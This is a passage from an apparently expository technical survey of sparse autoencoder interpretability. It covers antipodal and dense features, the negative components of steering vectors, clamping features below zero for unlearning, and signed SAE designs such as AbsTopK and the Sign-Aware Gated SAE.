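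Boilerplate could explain both ends of the neuron only if each end had a different kind, with tags, titles and web addresses at the negative end and disclaimers at the positive end. Disclaimers and adult material often appear on the same page, so both would be at the same end of a neuron that responded to adult websites in general.

Some evidence also suggests that neurons rarely specialise in fixed wording. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the feature activated on the phrase itself in its top example. The figure was close to zero for neurons in dense models, and 20.1 percent for neurons in one mixture-of-experts model. An exact phrase such as "18 or older" is therefore a more plausible explanation for an SAE feature than for a neuron in a dense model, though such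 a neuron could still respond to a looser style of website text.

Pairs of nearly identical texts would test this more directly. Weng and colleagues built 10,000 pairs by having a language model rewrite a query to leave out one concept while changing as little else as possible. They counted how often each feature was active on the original but not on the rewritten version. To test for boilerplate, one could instead keep an adult passage and remove the tags, links and disclaimers around it. These have to be removed before the model runs, because earlier text affects activations on later tokens. If the activation rises from −9 to nearly zero, the boilerplate was responsible, but if it stays near −9, the passage itself is enough.

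The reverse test keeps the boilerplate and changes the subject, using pages from wine shops and tobacco sellers, which also ask visitors to confirm their age. If the neuron responds to age checks themselves, it should react to those pages about as strongly as to adult ones. A third kind of pair keeps the subject and changes only the stance, for example by replacing a passage with a warning about that passage. If the contrast explanation is right, the activation should change sign even when neither version contains website text.

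### Overlap with a strong unrelated signal

The cluster could also be a side effect of something else that adult pages have in common. Suppose many adult pages in a corpus consist of long lists of keywords, and the model has a strong signal for keyword lists. Even a slight overlap between that signal and the feature would then be enough to put these pages at the negative end, as with the software licence that scored lowest on the hot-weather feature.

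In a gated neuron, the signal affects both the gate and the up value. At a strength of 30, with overlaps of 0.1 with the gate weights and −0.1 with the up weights, the signal gives a gate value of 3, an up value of −3 and an activation of about −8.6. Doubling the strength to 60 makes the activation about −35.9, roughly four times as large. A gated neuron's extremes can therefore be more sensitive to a few very strong signals than the lowest pre-activations of an SAE feature, which change only in proportion to the signal.

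However, accidental overlap is a less likely, though still possible, explanation for a neuron's strongest negative activations than for an SAE feature's bottom list. A neuron's negative activations reach later layers, so training is more likely to reduce accidental overlap there than in a standard SAE feature, which discards its negative pre-activations.

A keyword list about car parts would help test whether the adult pages score low because of their format or their topic. If the list scores as low as those pages, while adult material in ordinary prose does not, format is the better explanation. Another test would be to subtract the keyword-list signal from the activation vector and recompute the gate and up values. If the signal is strong and overlaps with many neurons by accident, the same pages should also appear at the extremes of neurons unrelated to adult content.

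SAE features can help identify the signal, but the result may depend on the SAE. Weng and colleagues measured how much decoder directions overlapped in SAEs that allowed different numbers of active features per token. The overlap decreased as that number rose from 20 to 500, then increased as it rose further. If a supposed keyword-list signal accounts for the neuron's activation in one SAE but not in another trained on the same layer, the explanation may reflect how the first SAE divided the vector rather than what drives the neuron.

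## One-sided features for two-sided directions: opposite pairs and steering vectors

Some directions in a language model carry information on both sides of zero. A standard SAE feature can only add its decoder direction, so the SAE may need a second feature that points the opposite way, which makes the two an antipodal pair.

Suppose a model stores how formal a text is along a direction $\mathbf{d}$, with a contract at 6 and a text message at −4. One feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ can rebuild the contract's value, and another with decoder direction $-\mathbf{d}$ can rebuild the text message's. For any amount $s$,

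$$s\,\mathbf{d} = \text{ReLU}(s)\,\mathbf{d} + \text{ReLU}(-s)\,(-\mathbf{d})$$

and at most one of the two terms is above zero. Contracts are then among the top-activating examples of the first feature, and text messages are among those of the second.

### When an SAE uses two features

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out when the second feature is worth having. The analysis covers an ideal SAE that reconstructs a single quantity, with a small penalty on the sum of its activations. The SAE adds a constant, its decoder bias, to every reconstruction. It needs a feature that points up to reconstruct tokens above the constant and one that points down for tokens below it. The penalty depends on the tokens' average distance from the constant, which is smallest when the constant is the median.

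If more than half of all tokens have the quantity's lowest value, that value is the median. Nothing lies below it, so one feature is enough. Otherwise the median is usually somewhere in the middle and the SAE needs two features. The following invented quantities can each take the values 0, 4 and 10:

| Quantity | Tokens at 0 | Tokens at 4 | Tokens at 10 | Penalty with constant 0 (one feature) | Penalty with constant 4 (two features) |
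|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usually absent | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Usually present | 30% | 40% | 30% | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The downward feature for the second quantity is active on tokens where that quantity is 0. A feature's opposite may therefore mean only "less of this than usual". If the quantity were formality, the downward feature could be active on text that is neutral rather than informal.

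One quantity also needs at most two features. Dorrell found that a small cluster of extreme values does not need its own feature. The theory leaves out much of a real SAE, including the encoder and the thousands of other features, but it predicts that neither feature in a pair should be active on more than half of all tokens. This matches the features that researchers have found.

### Dense features and antipodal pairs

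Most SAE features are active on a tiny share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that such features were a fault of training, because their top examples are hard to interpret.

Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. To find out whether dense features come in opposite pairs, they gave each feature an antipodality score:

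$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. If another feature has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.97 with feature $i$, the product is 0.92. Two near-identical features would also give a high product, but the researchers found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

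Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30 percent of tokens, while rarer features tended to score much lower. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2. Antipodal pairs are thus common among dense features, which are a small minority of all features.

The researchers also tested whether dense features come from the model or from SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the space spanned by its dense features from the model's activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features gave the same result, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

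If SAE training produced dense features regardless of its input, they should have reappeared after the removal. The experiment therefore supports the view that the model itself has signals present on much of its text. It does not show that each dense feature matches one such signal because, as Sun and colleagues note, dense features may together cover the right space while each one points along a mixture of the model's own directions.

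### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six kinds:

- Position features follow how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding features stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow whichever topic is current.
- Nullspace features lie largely in directions with little direct effect on the scores of next tokens. The combined activation of one such pair closely follows how uncertain the model's prediction is.
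- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of many next tokens that begin with the same letter. They are dense only in the final layer, and some have no close opposite.
- Meaningful-word features depend on the token's part of speech.
- PCA features rebuild the first principal component, the direction along which the model's activation vectors vary most. A single antipodal pair covers most of it.

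These kinds account for less than half of all dense features. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

In one layer 2 pair, a person can interpret both features. In a sample document, feature 15089 is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and feature 13092 is active on proper nouns and on function words such as "the", "in" and "a". Someone who saw only feature 15089's examples might guess that the opposite feature is active on function words, but would miss the proper nouns.

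Other pairs change meaning from one text to the next. Features 7541 and 2009 in layer 12, for example, form an antipodal pair. In one text, 7541 seems to track facts about a casino and 2009 the search for a buyer. In another, they seem to track healthcare and a press conference.

To test this, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed its vectors towards one feature or the other. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. It rated 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 percent when they came from other texts. The difference suggests that each side picks out something specific within a text but has no fixed topic across texts, although both sides might also share an abstract meaning that the judge could not recognise. Top examples drawn from a whole corpus would make either feature look incoherent.

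### How to find a feature's partner

If a feature has an antipodal partner, the partner's top-activating examples are the best place to look for the feature's opposite. A researcher can also use the antipodality score to find this partner, by comparing the feature with every other feature in the SAE, keeping only those for which both cosines are negative, and choosing the one for which the product of the cosines is largest.

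The search needs to take the sign of the cosine into account, because a method that looks for the largest absolute cosine could return a near-copy instead of an opposite. The size matters too, because the search always returns the best available candidate, even if nothing in the SAE points the other way. The product of the two cosines is typically above 0.9 for the dense pairs, whereas cosines of −0.3 and −0.4 give only 0.12, and a feature with that score has no real partner. Another useful check is whether the two features are rarely active on the same token, since two sides of one quantity should not be active together.

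The partner's list is closely related to the feature's own bottom list. If the two encoder vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions, the partner's top-activating examples would be the texts with the feature's lowest pre-activations, in the same order. Training the partner would then have indirectly ordered those values. With a cosine of −0.95 instead of −1, a strong unrelated signal could still put different texts at the top of the partner's list and the bottom of the feature's, so the partner's list is safer to read.

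### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

A network may also store two unrelated concepts in opposite directions to save space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in small networks trained on made-up data. Each network was trained to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. The numbers stood for concepts, and most were zero because most concepts are absent from any given text.

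In the simplest case, the network has one dimension for two concepts, A and B. It can store A as a positive value and B as a negative one. It recovers A by applying a ReLU to the stored value, and B by reversing the sign first.

| A | B | Stored value | Recovered A | Recovered B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

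The network makes no errors when only one concept is present, because the ReLU removes the negative value that this concept causes in the other's output. It fails when both are present, which seldom happens if the concepts are rare. The loss from those few cases can be smaller than the gain from representing a second concept.

Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in larger networks. Networks trained to store 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions tended to arrange them in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity. The concepts were statistically independent, so no two were natural opposites.

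In a further experiment, the researchers made some concepts mutually exclusive, and the networks tended to place those in opposite directions. Real opposites such as "too hot" and "too cold" may well be placed this way because they seldom describe the same thing. But cricket scores and organic chemistry also seldom occur together, so a network could place them in opposite directions too. A reader comparing the top examples of the two matching SAE features might then invent a contrast between sport and science.

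Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Even in the toy models, very rare concepts led to more complicated arrangements, such as five concepts in a pentagon. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that opposite pairs of rare concepts are uncommon in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, since rare features tended to have low antipodality scores. Packing explains their dense pairs less naturally, because two signals that are each present on a third of all tokens would often occur on the same token and interfere if they were independent.

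The values between the two ends can help distinguish two concepts packed into one direction from a single two-sided quantity such as formality. With two packed concepts, most texts should be close to zero, with a small group far out on each side. With a single quantity, many texts should have intermediate values and should also read as intermediate. A standard SAE can represent either arrangement with an antipodal pair, so finding such a pair does not show which one is present.

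### Negative components of steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Using an SAE's encoder to interpret a steering vector as a combination of features gives misleading results, for reasons that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

They studied vectors made from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with an answer that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activation vectors on the two answers:

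$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}\left(\mathbf{x}^{+} - \mathbf{x}^{-}\right)$$

If each activation vector is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, the constant cancels, and

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the feature's average activations on the two sets of prompts. A feature with an average of 2 on the positive prompts and 9 on the negative ones has a coefficient of −7. The steering vector therefore has negative components even though no feature was ever negative on a prompt. Adding the vector to a model's activations reduces whatever those features represent.

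A standard encoder cannot output a negative coefficient such as −7, so it outputs zero, which makes the feature look irrelevant. It can also assign the effect to a different feature. Mayne and colleagues made a steering vector for corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 14004 of the layer 14 SAE was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set. Subtracting 7 units of 14004's direction therefore has the same effect along 3517's direction as adding about 5.7 units of 3517's. The encoder gave 14004 an activation of zero and made 3517 active, so a reader would have mistaken 3517 for the relevant feature.

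To estimate how common negative components are, the researchers ran the SAE on the prompts themselves. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative ones. They then repeated the comparison for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences had negative coefficients.

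A share near one half is unsurprising, because the signs of the coefficients depend on which answers the researchers call positive. Swapping the two sets would turn 58 negative coefficients into 42. Either way, the encoder would miss about half of the largest differences. The counts do not measure how much each feature contributes to the change in behaviour. Measuring that would require experiments on one feature at a time.

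The encoder's bias causes a separate problem. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activation vectors, so the bias can outweigh the steering vector's own effect on the feature activations. When Mayne and colleagues passed a vector of zeros through the SAE, the most active feature had an activation of 89.06. The same feature had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector, and the two vectors shared four of their top five features.

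Making the steering vector longer does not solve this, because it does not restore the components that the subtraction removed. Ordinary activation vectors all share these components, and the SAE's bias compensates for them.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activation vectors first and subtracting the feature activations afterwards. This keeps the SAE's inputs normal and lets the differences be negative, but it relies on two imperfect reconstructions per pair of prompts. They had not yet tested whether a vector built this way would steer the model as well as the original.

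Even with a perfect decomposition, the meaning of a steering vector can depend on the text. Suppose the features for formal and informal writing point in opposite directions, and we add 5 units in the formal direction. On neutral text, where both features are at zero, this raises the formal feature to 5. On text where the informal feature is at 8, it lowers that feature to 3 and leaves the formal one at zero. Mayne and colleagues point out that the vector alone doesn't determine whether it adds to one feature or subtracts from its opposite.

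### Forcing a feature below zero

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) forced standard features below zero to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they replaced its activation with a fixed negative number, which subtracted a multiple of its decoder direction.

One feature in gemma-2b-it, an earlier Gemma model, responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, for which the correct answer was A. The model's answers changed as they lowered the value:

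| Value given to the feature | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, perhaps because other parts of the activation vector carried the same information. The values that worked are large, with −20 almost twice as far from zero as the feature's highest activation in the biology questions, which was 10.88. The intervention did little damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. For the question with four options, the intervention produced a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 possible orders.

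A control experiment gives reason to doubt that the feature's negative side represents false or missing knowledge of evolution. Farrell and colleagues again used biology features to detect relevant text, but then subtracted the decoder directions of randomly chosen features. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked about as well as the original ones. The selectivity there may have come mostly from when the intervention happened, and a large change in almost any direction may have been enough to spoil the answer. The original directions did matter in the newer gemma-2-2b-it, where random ones removed much less knowledge.

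The method also had side effects when the researchers used many features at once. In gemma-2-2b-it, it harmed performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than an existing method that retrains the model, although it harmed predictions on web text less.

Later work deliberately separates detection from intervention. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a "Refusal Clamp", which monitors a set of selected features. If any of them exceeds a threshold, the method sets a different feature, which an automated label associates with refusal, to a negative value. If negative values meant the opposite of a feature's label, this should make the model less likely to refuse, which would conflict with the method's goal of stopping it from sharing hazardous knowledge.

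The effect of a negative value is easier to predict if a concept is known to lie in the opposite direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, where the researcher knows every concept's direction. The network stored concepts 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions. The same SAE feature had the closest decoder direction to both concepts, ignoring sign. It was active on every input that contained concept 1 and on none of 500 inputs that contained concept 8.

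When Bal then forced this feature below zero on inputs without concept 8, the network's output for concept 8 rose by 310 times the average change in its other outputs. The other four cases of this kind, from two SAEs, gave ratios between 143 and 261. So the feature was useless for detecting concept 8 but very effective for producing it. Bal's matching ignored sign and kept only the closest feature, so it may have missed a separate feature for concept 8 in the same SAE. The results come from one small network whose concepts are meaningless random numbers.

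Setting a feature to −5 should change a language model's activation vector in roughly the same way as setting a feature with the exact opposite direction to 5. The opposite feature's top examples would then suggest the effect of the negative setting, but an experiment still has to confirm it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) compared pairs of supposedly opposite one-sided features with single features that can take either sign. Only the single features worked as two-way controls on the model's output.

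## Sparse autoencoders that allow negative activations

In a signed SAE, one feature can replace an antipodal pair, meaning two features that point in opposite directions. A formality feature, for example, could activate at 6 on a contract and −4 on a text message, which would put text messages among its bottom-activating examples. The decoder uses these negative activations, so training affects how they rank examples. But training doesn't require the two ends to have opposite meanings, and the best evidence so far suggests that they seldom do.

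### Where the ban on negative values comes from

Zhu and colleagues, who proposed a signed SAE called AbsTopK in October 2025, start from the problem that an ideal encoder would solve for each activation vector:

$$\min_{\mathbf{f}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x}-(W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\|^2+\lambda R(\mathbf{f})$$

As in the training loss, $R$ is a penalty for using features. The proximal gradient method is a standard way to solve such problems. It alternates between a step that reduces the error and a step that applies the penalty. If every activation starts at zero, the first error step gives $W_{\text{dec}}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})$, the projection of the centred vector onto each decoder direction.

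An SAE stops after one round, which gives only an approximate solution. To make up for this, it replaces the fixed weights in the error step with learned encoder weights and a learned bias. The result is the list of pre-activations $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The penalty step then chooses the activations that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\pi}\|^2+\lambda R(\mathbf{f})$$

and this step is the activation function. Each standard function comes from a different penalty combined with a ban on negative values. Without the ban, each penalty gives a two-sided function instead:

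| Penalty | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the activations' sizes | ReLU, shifted by $\lambda$ | Moves every value towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero |
| Number of active features | JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ | Keeps any value whose size exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
| At most $k$ active features | TopK | AbsTopK |

The second row is the easiest to check by hand. For one feature, keeping the pre-activation $\pi$ adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and setting it to zero adds $\pi^2/2$. Keeping it gives a lower loss when $|\pi|$ is larger than $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, so the threshold is 2 when $\lambda = 2$. For a pre-activation of −5, setting it to zero adds 12.5, while keeping it would add only 2. JumpReLU still outputs zero because it doesn't allow negative activations, not because of the sparsity penalty.

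### How AbsTopK chooses its values

AbsTopK keeps the $k$ pre-activations that are furthest from zero, with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE has four features and $k = 2$:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-activation | 3 | −5 | 1 | −2 |
| TopK | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AbsTopK | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps the 1 as its second value and discards the −5. The squared distance between its output and the pre-activations is 25 + 4 = 29, compared with 1 + 4 = 5 for AbsTopK.

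A bottom list for an AbsTopK feature can rank the activations themselves, with zeros between the negative and positive values. As in TopK, the cut-off varies from token to token, so the list shows only the lowest values that met the cut-off for their token.

### Reconstruction and task results

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers of each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 features for every dimension of the activation vector. For the main comparisons they set $k$, the number of active features per token, to about a tenth of the number of dimensions, which is 51 for Pythia-70M and 256 for Qwen3-4B. These settings are dense compared with SAEs that have only 10 or 20 active features per token.

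AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels tested. When the reconstructions replaced the model's own vectors, AbsTopK also preserved the model's predictions best in most cases.

They then ran six tests from SAEBench, a public set of SAE evaluations, on eight combinations of model and layer. AbsTopK came first on all eight in two of the tests:

| Test | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
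|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.14–0.27 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.18–0.35 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.14–0.36 | 0.20–0.39 | 0.22–0.45 |

The first test uses a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. For instance, a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses may use gender to predict profession. Researchers delete the SAE features related to gender and measure how much of the possible improvement in accuracy this produces. In the second test, they delete the features most relevant to one class of text and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

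On the other four tests, AbsTopK was best in 24 of 32 comparisons, tied in one and behind in seven.

A two-sided gender feature has an advantage in the first test because deleting it removes the signals for both men and women, whereas a standard SAE may need two deletions. Wieciech and colleagues left both tests out of their study because a 2026 audit had cast doubt on the tests' reliability.

Zhu and colleagues also compared steering methods on HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3. TopK reached 78.2, JumpReLU 79.1, and difference-in-means 80.6. Difference-in-means builds a steering vector from labelled examples, like the vectors Mayne and colleagues studied. The knowledge score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to between 75.0 and 75.8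 with the others. In the other three comparisons, difference-in-means had a slightly higher safety score than AbsTopK, but AbsTopK's knowledge score was at least as high. The gaps are often under one point, and Zhu and colleagues report no margins of error.

SAEs that allow negative activations do not always reconstruct better. In tests by Wieciech and colleagues on the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, with 64 active features per token, AbsTopK reproduced 66.6 percent of the variance in the vectors, while a Gated SAE, which does not allow negative activations, reproduced 71.1 percent. The two designs also have different encoders, so the gap does not isolate the effect of sign.

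### One feature for "man" and "woman"

The direct evidence that an AbsTopK feature can be interpretable at both its positive and negative ends comes from a single feature, number 15741. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Zhu and colleagues show its activations on three pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One pair begins "The man who had traveled across" and "The woman who had traveled across". The feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in all three pairs.

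Changing one word is a good way to rule out differences in topic. (One pair has a man "focused on her work", but this is harmless because later words cannot affect a token's activation in these models.) The pairs do not show what else activates the feature. Its strongest positive examples in a large corpus could be about something other than men, with "man" only a moderate case, and the same is true of its strongest negative examples. Looking at the top and bottom examples from a corpus would settle this.

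Zhu and colleagues do not count how many features are interpretable in both their positive and negative activations. They skipped SAEBench's automated interpretability test because they doubted its reliability, so their claim that AbsTopK features are more interpretable rests on this example and the task scores.

The narrower claim that signed features can replace antipodal pairs has better support. Dorrell points out that the pairs of dense features Sun and colleagues found in standard SAEs disappeared when the activation function allowed both positive and negative values. But the original pairs often had no fixed topic across texts, so merging a pair does not necessarily produce a feature that is easy to label.

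### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

Wieciech and colleagues introduced a different signed design in May 2026. It extends the Gated SAE (unrelated to the gated neurons of a language model), which uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set the size of its activation. This separation addresses shrinkage, in which a penalty on the size of activations makes an SAE underestimate them.

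Their encoder first projects the centred vector on the feature's own decoder direction, then scales and shifts the result to get a gate value:

$$t=\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}),\qquad g=\alpha t+\beta$$

The gate value determines which of three rules applies:

$$f=\begin{cases}\text{ReLU}(m_+t+c) & \text{if } g>\delta_+\\ -\text{ReLU}(-m_-t+c) & \text{if } g<-\delta_-\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

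The thresholds $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ mark the edges of a "dead zone" in which the feature is inactive. The parameters $m_+$ and $m_-$ set the scale of the activation on each side, and $c$ is an offset. Each feature has its own learned values for all five parameters. Wieciech and colleagues call the function Bi-Jump-ReLU because the activation can jump at either edge of the dead zone.

As an example, take a feature whose gate value equals $t$, with thresholds of 2 and 3, scales of 1 and no offset:

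| Projection $t$ | Activation |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| −2.5 | 0 |
| −4 | −4 |

The function does not subtract the thresholds from the values it keeps, so −4 remains −4. In trained SAEs, the median width of the dead zone was between about 7 and 12 standard deviations of the gate value, depending on the model and layer. A negative activation is therefore unusual for its feature.

The two thresholds are unnecessary because adding 0.5 to the gate value and using a threshold of 2.5 on both sides gives the same function as thresholds of 2 and 3. Using one scale for both signs also made almost no difference to reconstruction, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend the simpler symmetric version.

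The encoder and decoder share a direction, so ranking texts by encoder score gives the same order as ranking them by projection on the decoder direction, apart from ties at zero. This removes a difficulty with bottom lists for standard SAEs, where the two rankings can differ.

### Saving features on anticorrelated concepts

The design is meant for concepts that exclude each other, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". If a fraction $p$ of $N$ concepts come in exactly opposite pairs, and each pair shares one feature, the number of features needed falls from $N$ to

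$$N\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)$$

If 200 of 1,000 concepts form 100 such pairs, 900 features are enough, because each pair shares one feature. Each signed feature needs three more parameters than a one-sided one, which is negligible compared with the 2,048 numbers in a decoder direction. Signed features therefore save parameters once more than about 0.3 percent of concepts are paired.

Wieciech and colleagues first tested this on artificial vectors generated from 128 known directions, each of which could contribute a positive or a negative amount. A signed SAE with 128 features had a reconstruction error of 0.009963, almost the same as the 0.009956 of a Gated SAE with 256 features. A Gated SAE with 128 features had an error of 0.012981.

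Another artificial test used pairs of exact opposites packed into two dimensions. The signed SAE reliably assigned one feature to each pair only when a single pair was active at a time. When two or more were active, it did so for fewer than 5 percent of pairs. Real activation vectors contain many active concepts at once, but they also have far more than two dimensions.

In their main experiments, Wieciech and colleagues took vectors from three places in the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B: the outputs of an MLP layer and an attention layer, and the residual stream (the running vector passed between layers). They compared a signed SAE with 16,384 features to a Gated SAE with 32,768, both with 64 active features per token. The signed SAE reproduced between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the Gated SAE. Its share of dead features was lower in all six cases,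 by 35 to 82 points.

The signed SAE matched a Gated SAE of twice its size on the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, but this is less remarkable given that 73.7 percent of the larger SAE's features never activated, leaving roughly 8,600 in use. Nearly all of the signed SAE's 16,384 features were alive. It may have done well there because it kept more features in use, whether or not it also saved features by pairing concepts. Compared with a Gated SAE of its own size, it reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on both attention outputs and on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B.

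Some versions were also unstable. With 32,768 features on the same residual stream, reconstruction collapsed as soon as training began to adjust the thresholds. Resetting the thresholds of dead features prevented the collapse.

### How many features use both signs

Wieciech and colleagues counted a feature as using both signs if it had at least 32 activating tokens on each side, with enough variation to measure its scale. The figures below are for SAEs with 16,384 features:

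| Model | Source of vectors | Sign-Aware Gated SAE | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1B | MLP output | 28% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B | Attention output | 14% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | Residual stream | 48% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | MLP output | 77% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Attention output | 32% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Residual stream | 8% | 100% |

With the larger SAEs included, the range for the Sign-Aware Gated SAE was 4 to 77 percent. AbsTopK's figures are probably higher because it has no learned dead zone. It keeps any pre-activation far enough from zero, so a feature that represents one concept can easily come to represent something else with the opposite sign.

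Wieciech and colleagues stress that these figures measure the use of positive and negative activations, not whether the two signs have opposite meanings. A feature that is positive on sonnets and negative on car insurance counts as much as one that separates high pressure from low.

### What the two ends have in common

To find out how often a feature's two ends are opposites, Wieciech and colleagues tested 150 features that had both positive and negative activations, 25 from each of the six sources. For each end they took 12 excerpts, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. Two language models described each set without knowing which was positive, then judged how the two sets were related.

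The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 features, and called only two of them (1.5 percent) coherent opposites. One of the two contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. The judges called the two ends unrelated for 64 percent of the features, compared with 65 percent for random pairs of excerpt sets from different features. The rates were similar for 30 AbsTopK features (59 percent) and for 30 pairs of nearly opposite features in a Gated SAE (63 percent).

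Agreement between the judges was moderate, and when both sets came from the same end of one feature, they recognised a relation in only 75 percent of cases. They may therefore have missed some opposites, but errors on that scale could hardly have reduced a common pattern to two cases out of 135. A larger limitation is that only 36 percent of features had two ends that both judges found even partly interpretable. The models were also small, and larger ones might give clearer results.

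The audit is a useful check on hand-picked examples. Before the audit, the paper's motivating example was a Pythia-1B feature that activated positively on text about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and negatively on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Each end has an understandable theme, but few people would call the two themes opposites.

A feature's positive and negative activations usually had opposite effects on the model's output, even though their meanings were rarely opposite. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to a strong positive value and then to a strong negative one, and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. They scored the two sets of changes from −1 to 1, where 1 means exactly opposite effects. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK scored between 0.83 and 0.99.

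Adding and subtracting a random direction of the same length scored only between −0.35 and −0.49, because both changes tended to damage the model's predictions in similar ways. Strengthening each feature in turn from a nearly opposite Gated SAE pair scored no higher than −0.38. A signed feature can thus be a good two-way control even if its two lists of examples are unrelated. Similarly, a gated neuron's positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions but occur on different inputs.

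### Why better reconstruction does not imply opposite meanings

Reconstruction error does not measure whether features are meaningful, and part of AbsTopK's advantage may come from having more directions to choose from. An AbsTopK SAE with $n$ features gives exactly the same reconstructions as a TopK SAE with $2n$ features, built by adding a copy of each feature with its encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder direction negated.

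In the earlier example, the original features have pre-activations of (3, −5, 1, −2) and their twins have (−3, 5, −1, 2). The two largest of these eight numbers are 5 and 3. The 5 belongs to the twin of feature 2, which adds five times $-\mathbf{d}_2$, or equivalently subtracts five times $\mathbf{d}_2$.

Zhu and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same number of features, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions available as TopK. A TopK SAE of twice the size can represent everything the AbsTopK SAE can, and its directions don't have to be exact opposites. If a well-trained TopK SAE of that size reconstructed the vectors equally well, that would show that AbsTopK had saved parameters, but not that the concepts themselves come in opposite pairs.

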